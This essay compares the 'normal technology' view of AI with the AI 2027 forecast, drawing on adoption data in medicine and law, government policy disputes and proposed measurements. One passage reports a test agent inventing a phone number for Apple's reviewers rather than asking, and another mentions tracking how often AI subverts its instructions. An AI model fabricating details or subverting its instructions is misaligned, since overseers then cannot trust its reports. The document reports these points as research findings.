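The use of AI to help with diagnosis grew by five percentage points, after growing by only one between 2023 and 2024. It is still the least common use in the table, and it covers doctors consulting AI, not AI making the decision. So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But growth may speed up, since 45% of doctors who considered AI help with diagnosis relevant to their work were already using it or expected to be by the end of 2026.

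The line between paperwork and decisions is also less clear than it looks in the table. A doctor who asks a chatbot which treatment the guidelines recommend, and then prescribes it, would probably report using AI for a summary of standards of care, a use that tripled in two years. This could influence treatment a great deal without any hospital deciding to let AI choose treatments, which is close to what Alexander predicted.

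Some healthcare workers use AI without their organisation's approval. In a December 2025 Wolters Kluwer Health survey of 518 healthcare providers and administrators, 17% admitted to using unapproved AI tools, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. About one in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care. The real figures could be higher, because people may hesitate to admit breaking rules.

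*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, by Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, examines why doctors use general chatbots in their work. It analyses written answers from a winter 2023–24 survey of 357 Swedish doctors who already used AI. Some treated chatbots as a colleague they could ask for a second opinion, for example on rare cases or on which diseases might explain a set of symptoms. The doctors said that their official systems had gaps and that some knowledge was hard to find any other way. Under EU rules, software intended for diagnosis must pass an assessment before doctors use it on patients, and general chatbots had not passed one.

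The study doesn't show how common the practice was, since it left out doctors who did not use AI. But it does show that some Swedish doctors were consulting AI that nobody had approved while researchers in the same country were testing another kind with great care in the mammography trial.

Liability still limits doctors' use of AI. When the American Medical Association asked doctors which regulatory changes would make them trust and adopt AI, they ranked clear rules on who is liable for errors highest. This suggests that part of the limit could disappear quite suddenly if legislators or insurers settled who pays when AI is wrong, even if the models didn't improve.

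### Lawyers and judges

People in law have adopted AI faster than their firms have. The software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025, and 69% used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Only 46% of firms had adopted such tools, and 43% had no AI policy and no plans to write one. Another 9% had a written policy that they actively enforced.

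Of the respondents, 45% worked alone and so had no firm to bypass, and another 38% worked in firms of two to five lawyers. If these lawyers bypassed anything, it was their profession's slower ways of approving new tools. Respondents used general-purpose AI most often for letters and general research. Among its users, 43% also drafted documents with it, or about 30% of all respondents.

Clients often don't know that their lawyers use AI. In a survey of Britain and Ireland by Clio, another legal software company, 89% of legal professionals said they use AI in some capacity, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them this, Law Gazette reports.

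American federal judges use AI cautiously. In a random-sample survey, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The most common use was legal research, at 30%. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents that become part of a case. Fewer than 5% used it to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

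The percentages fit a sample of about 110 judges, so 1.8% is probably two judges, and the true share could be several times higher. Even so, the contrast between research and rulings is large. Unfamiliarity can't explain it, because *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026) found that 38% of the judges used AI at least weekly outside work. Professional norms seem to be limiting AI's use in rulings, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

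The same norms have been much less effective at stopping lawyers from citing cases that AI made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. By December 2025 it held about 712 decisions from around the world, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In the same database, Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that rate the 2026 total would be about 465, a little over twice the 2025 total.

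Lawyers' use of AI had also roughly doubled, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they have become more careless. But years of embarrassing penalties have not ended the problem, and neither have specialised tools. Legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still invent things 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

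Courts have begun to adapt to AI. At least one American state now requires anyone filing a court document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule puts the responsibility on the filer instead of trying to keep AI out of legal work, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control.

### Do governments treat AI as an ordinary technology?

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

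In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

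A military that insists on using AI without restrictions is not a cautious late adopter, so the dispute supports Alexander's forecast. But the dispute went through contracts, statutes and appeals, as disputes with other suppliers do. Governments had already raised similar worries that foreign makers of telephone networks and antivirus software might control their products after selling them. It is unusual, though, for an American company to be treated this way after trying to limit what its own government did.

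President Trump's language has been far more dramatic than the policy. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and then told the United Nations that AI should be renamed "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

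*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such words do harm, because people who talk about software as if it were a mind worry about the wrong things and write poor laws. The criticism applies as much to AI companies' warnings as to the president's slogans. But the new name has changed forms and press releases more than the rules on what companies may build.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's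 AI* (2026).

Countries that don't build the strongest models can have different priorities. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India has a more immediate concern than a slowdown, which is adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences. A country that mostly wants more people to use AI is treating it much as it would treat electricity.

### The argument over extraordinary intervention

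Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the normal technology thesis and accepted that it fits the economic evidence. He noted that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. But he thought AI's dangers were different, because it can develop new abilities that surprise even its developers. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

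Narayanan and Kapoor answered in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. Such an intervention can still be right, but it needs a stronger justification.

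| Measure | Acts before anyone has shown harm? | Restricts people not directly responsible? | Goes around normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification apps | No | Partly, since it covers the makers of the apps | No |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly, since courts reviewed it only afterwards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes | No, since Congress would have to pass it |

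The bill would change far more than the designation, but it is the more normal of the two by the third criterion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI.

Their main argument against strict controls is that such controls would not work for long. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are at most months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps control the movement of researchers. It would then have to do something similar for the next powerful technology.

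Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience. This means helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses that computer attacks could exploit. It also means guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws. These have long been far better at this than people, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions are painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

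Resilience only works if someone is left to recover. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a January essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes all other resilience as "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. In early March 2020, people could still say that a global COVID pandemic depended on unproven assumptions, and those who waited for proof prepared too late.

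This objection is strong if one gives extinction even a modest probability, but it doesn't show that a ban would hold. A ban that delayed the leading companies by a year and then collapsed might leave everyone worse prepared. The AI Futures Project makes a more practical argument against relying on resilience alone, which is that the more widely powerful AI has spread, the less a government can do in an emergency. Similarly, after a large attack, a government could tighten sanctions much more easily with a few big banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

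Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, that the federal government is bad at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. Dean Ball (2026) made a similar complaint about a lack of urgency in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, written with a co-author from the other party. Critics can also argue that if ordinary policymaking is failing, a resilience policy that depends on it may fail too, and the autumn's cyberattacks came before much of the work on resilience was done.

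The two approaches can work together, because a delay is valuable if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a delay for testing models before release, which they rank low on their scale of extraordinary measures, but they reject controls that are meant to last. The restricted release of Mythos Preview was also meant to give defenders time. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October, the government could use an emergency power to block a model only if it showed a judge an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill too weak, and they may well be right, since evidence of an imminent catastrophe could arrive too late for a hearing.

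People can also reach similar policies from opposite premises. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reasons. It argues that AI is abnormal and that the West must therefore not slow its defences. *Radical Optionality* falls between the two camps. It argues that governments should now build the capacity to govern transformative AI, because such AI is a real possibility within ten years and its effects are deeply uncertain. So we can infer little from a government's policy about which view it holds, and even less about which view is true.

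### Is the backlash a speed limit or a sign of a break?

Most of the reactions to AI in 2026 have precedents. Thompson notes that American meatpacking and coal mining were chaotic at first, before safety rules caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that terrorists' use of dynamite led to wider government surveillance, and that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

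The public would have lost a great deal if the restrictions on encryption had lasted, but few people now regret the rules on meat. Nuclear power is the clearest example of politics holding a technology back for decades, and the AI Futures Project counts the delay among the things people now regret. Being unpopular didn't make nuclear power any less a technology, so public resistance can be one of the external limits that the normal technology thesis describes.

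Some of the opposition doesn't depend on any forecast. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejected the word "normal" in a November talk to educators, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). If teachers refuse a tool because they don't want it in their classrooms, it spreads more slowly, however capable it is.

Other parts of the reaction are harder to match with the past. In its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists points out that nuclear weapons and the internet began inside government, while private companies lead in AI, so the state starts with less control. Legislators have also rarely tried to outlaw a machine before anyone has built it. But a bill of this kind shows what its sponsors fear, and it would be good evidence of a coming break with the past only if they knew something about AI that other people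 did not.

The backlash also slows what is visible and local much more than it slows research inside AI companies. Voters can stop a data centre and a school board can forbid a chatbot, but neither can see how an AI company uses its newest model in its own research. Unless lawmakers find a way to regulate that research, or voters cut off enough computing power to slow it, public resistance will mainly delay the ordinary uses of AI, while the process that *AI 2027* describes continues inside the companies.

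## Which future measurements could tell the two views apart?

The most informative measurement would be how much AI speeds up AI research, but for now only AI companies can make it. Outsiders can more easily measure how much people use AI and what agents can do, though many of the likely results would fit both views. In November 2025 the two teams wrote in Asterisk that they were working together on metrics that could distinguish between their forecasts early.

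### Published lists of indicators

Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI listed indicators to watch at the start of 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could make a good case for, and looked for early differences between them. By AGI he meant AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

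The results by late 2026 are mixed. Companies are still spending heavily on data centres, models have made great progress on hard exams and in mathematics, and agents work for days on some software projects. But agents are still not robust enough for much unattended work, and most workers use AI lightly. Newman also looked for at least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably one that lets a model keep learning as it works. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this has happened, because a company can announce a striking result without explaining whether it came from a new technique or from more computing power.

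Newman would not count slow adoption caused by regulation or entrenched interests as evidence of slow progress towards AGI, unless those barriers also held back AI development. He makes a partial exception for inertia. If people don't use AI because fitting it into their work takes too much effort, AI may still be much less flexible than a new employee. Surveys should therefore ask people whether they use AI and, if they don't, why not.

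*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, connects each indicator to a question that divides experts. Scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems help to show whether current methods are enough for AGI. The share of AI research done by AI is evidence about how suddenly capabilities could grow, while productivity statistics show how quickly capabilities change the economy. The results of ever larger training runs show whether adding computing power still improves models. Keeping these questions apart prevents the common mistake of treating weak productivity growth as evidence about self-improvement.

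Sarma and colleagues warn against letting indicators trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about their importance when AI crosses them. They do recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

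Even these triggers would be hard to apply. Agents rewrote GitHub's Copilot software, a job that would once have taken a team a year or two, but an engineer supervised them. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which is close to 50% of those tasks but not 50% of AI research. A usable trigger has to specify how much supervision it allows and what work its percentage covers.

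*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies. Under the forecastability test, AI is on that path as long as simple scaling models predict its performance. If those predictions failed abruptly across many fields, that would suggest a break. Under the resource-constraint test, AI is on the path as long as computing power, energy and data limit its progress. The other three tests are whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether harm grows faster than oversight, and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years.

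The first two tests need to be more precise. Predictable progress can still be abnormally fast. A quantity that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, and someone who knew the doubling time could forecast this perfectly. Predictions can also fail because progress stalls. *AI 2027* would be supported only if results repeatedly exceeded the trend in unrelated fields.

Scarce computing power also fits both views, since a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would use every chip it could get. The views differ on how much progress each unit of computing power will produce. The compute multiplier in TasteVal measures part of this.

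### Tests in the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing agents on many benchmarks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they announced a plan to turn it into an early-warning system that identifies when agents are capable enough to transform a particular field. They consider this capability necessary but not always sufficient for a transformation. The leaderboard could therefore show when capability stops being the obstacle. If practice in the field then barely changed for ten years, external limits would be the likely reason, whereas a change within months would show that those limits were weak. This test works only if the thresholds are public before any agent crosses them.

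Benchmarks may be a poor basis for such warnings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can overstate an agent's ability. Scores can also understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots. The paper recommends adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, messy task, usually in a real setting. Researchers may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and they study the record of its actions instead of relying on an average score.

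For their first evaluation, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a virtual Mac and its own email and developer accounts. The researchers were mainly interested in the work beyond coding, which included hosting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. The setup took about eight hours of staff time, and the team held two dry runs without Apple's submission process. They also told the agent that it was being tested and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

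The agent took 45 minutes to build and submit an app for breathing exercises, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The researchers had to step in once for an avoidable reason, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and the app's sound switch did nothing. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved it. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it, because spammers might soon be able to submit thousands of apps.

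The agent's 45 minutes were about 0.3% of the time from start to approval, so a faster agent would barely have sped up the app's release. This is a small example of an external speed limit. But Apple could remove much of the delay by letting AI review apps, so the limit depends partly on how much Apple trusts AI.

A single success also reveals little about reliability, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that fails 70% of the time would still pass a single test 30% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs *n* attempts without a failure, where

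0.99^n ≤ 0.05

This gives about 300 attempts, which would cost $300,000 at $1,000 each but only $7,500 at $25 each. One success is enough warning that agents can do something, and cheaper agents will make it easier to test whether they can do it reliably.

### Would anyone recognise AGI?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within ten years would count against their thesis. But in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no event as obvious as a nuclear explosion would show that AGI had arrived. Some definitions of AGI depend on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. No laboratory can test this, because it depends on what society lets AI do. An AI that isn't allowed to run medical experiments on people can't replace a medical researcher, however capable it is. Other definitions depend on whether AI understands and reasons as people do,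 which is hard to observe. Most of the rest depend on benchmarks, which have the weaknesses already described.

In that essay, they wrote that people could meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. By September 2025, they thought people might not be able to identify it even then. This makes their concession less valuable, because nobody can check whether its condition has been met and hold them to it.

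The problem is less serious for strong AGI than for looser definitions. If companies sold strong AGI, employers would have little reason to hire people for work on a computer, and that change would be easy to notice. A system that a company kept to itself would be much harder to recognise.

Toner (2026), a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends replacing "AGI" with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as people. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, suggests tracking how much data AI needs to learn a new task, which would at least partly measure adaptability. The *AI 2027* team's argument that self-improvement would quickly affect the outside world would be much stronger if systems built for AI research also began to learn other work from a few examples.

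### Work changes as AI takes it over

Narayanan and Kapoor call people "a moving target" because workers move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Measuring automation against a fixed list of tasks therefore becomes misleading. Suppose an office has 100 tasks, AI takes over 50 of them, and the staff take on 50 new ones. AI now does 50% of the original list but only 33% of the 150 tasks on the current list, and the staff still have 100 tasks.

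An updated list can mislead in the other direction. Suppose agents also do 400 minor jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as making dashboards that few people need. AI's share of the current list rises to 82%, although the staff's work hasn't changed.

A better measure would be how long people do a new task before AI takes it over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep finding harder work that AI can't do, so if they are right, this period should remain long. If strong AGI is approaching, the period should shrink towards zero, because strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks. Economists could estimate the period by noting when a task first appears in job advertisements and later asking workers whether AI does it.

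### The most telling data are inside AI companies

Newman thought the most important indicator was probably how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would see it. CSET warns that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics to make the automation of AI R&D more visible. Companies would survey their staff, record how researchers spend their time, and track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions or subverts its instructions. They would also report how much of their research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as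 industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate some of the other metrics, such as the number of researchers, from public sources.

Most of these metrics are ambiguous by themselves. Capital's share of spending rises if AI replaces researchers, but it also rises if chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a much clearer warning than either change alone.

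Companies also have reasons not to publish. Sarma and colleagues note that a company reporting alone may help its competitors or attract regulators, so they suggest industry agreements, with government help if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish some figures anyway, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has said how high the figures would have to be before it limited its use of AI in research.

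More data may not end the dispute, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. CSET gives the example of AI that struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software that developers will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, one side sees accelerating progress and the other sees AI finishing the easy tasks before it stalls.

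### Six measurements with deadlines

Thresholds and dates make it harder to explain results away. Those marked with an asterisk are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal. A result between the two thresholds would leave the question open.

| Measurement | Who could make it | Favours a break with precedent | Favours the normal technology thesis | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours in which people use AI | Economists who survey workers | Above 20%* | Below 8%* | August 2028* |
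| Share of high-stakes decisions that AI makes without a person's review | Regulators and insurers, from random samples of cases | Above 10% in at least three regulated fields* | Below 1% in nearly all fields* | End of 2030* |
| Speed of whole AI research projects with AI, compared with the speed without it | AI companies, with outside auditors | More than 5 times as fast* | Less than twice as fast* | End of 2028* |
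| Time from a successful trial of AI in breast cancer screening to its use in half of a country's clinics | Health agencies | Less than 2 years* | More than 5 years* | January 2031* |
| Reliability of one general-purpose agent at unfamiliar errands on ordinary websites | Independent testers | 300 varied errands without a serious failure* | Reliable at only a few kinds of errand | 2030 to 2035 |
| Time before AI takes over a new task from people | Economists, from job advertisements and surveys | Halves every two years* | Stays about the same | End of 2030* |

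The share of working hours would have to almost double every year to rise from 5.3% in August 2026 to 20% two years later. At its recent growth of about 14% a year, it would reach only 6.9% by then. As agents do more work alone, the survey should also ask how long the agents' work would have taken a person.

In their joint statement, the two sides disagree about when AI agents will be able to book a flight reliably. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will fix the failures that prevent this, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

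For screening, the delay between trial results and adoption can be measured from January 2026, when the full results of the Swedish trial came out. One kind of screening can't represent all of medicine, so health agencies should repeat the measurement with later tools and check whether the delay is getting shorter.

To measure how much AI speeds up research, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI and give them equal computing power. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used AI would decide when each project had succeeded. Under the bottleneck formula, research can become more than five times as fast only if AI speeds up more than 80% of the work. Competing companies are unlikely to take AI away from good researchers for months, but they might agree to give some teams year-old models. That would show how much a year of AI progress had sped up research,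 but not the full effect of using AI.

Measurements outside AI companies could weaken the normal technology thesis more than they could support it. If clinics adopted AI within two years, or AI made many high-stakes decisions alone, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. But slow adoption in clinics would be only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, whose scenario barely depends on them. How much AI speeds up research could be strong evidence against either view. In their November 2026 update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts forward and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AI still made research less than twice as fast at the end of 2028, that forecast would have proved wrong, unless governments or companies had deliberately slowed down. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation could still be right.
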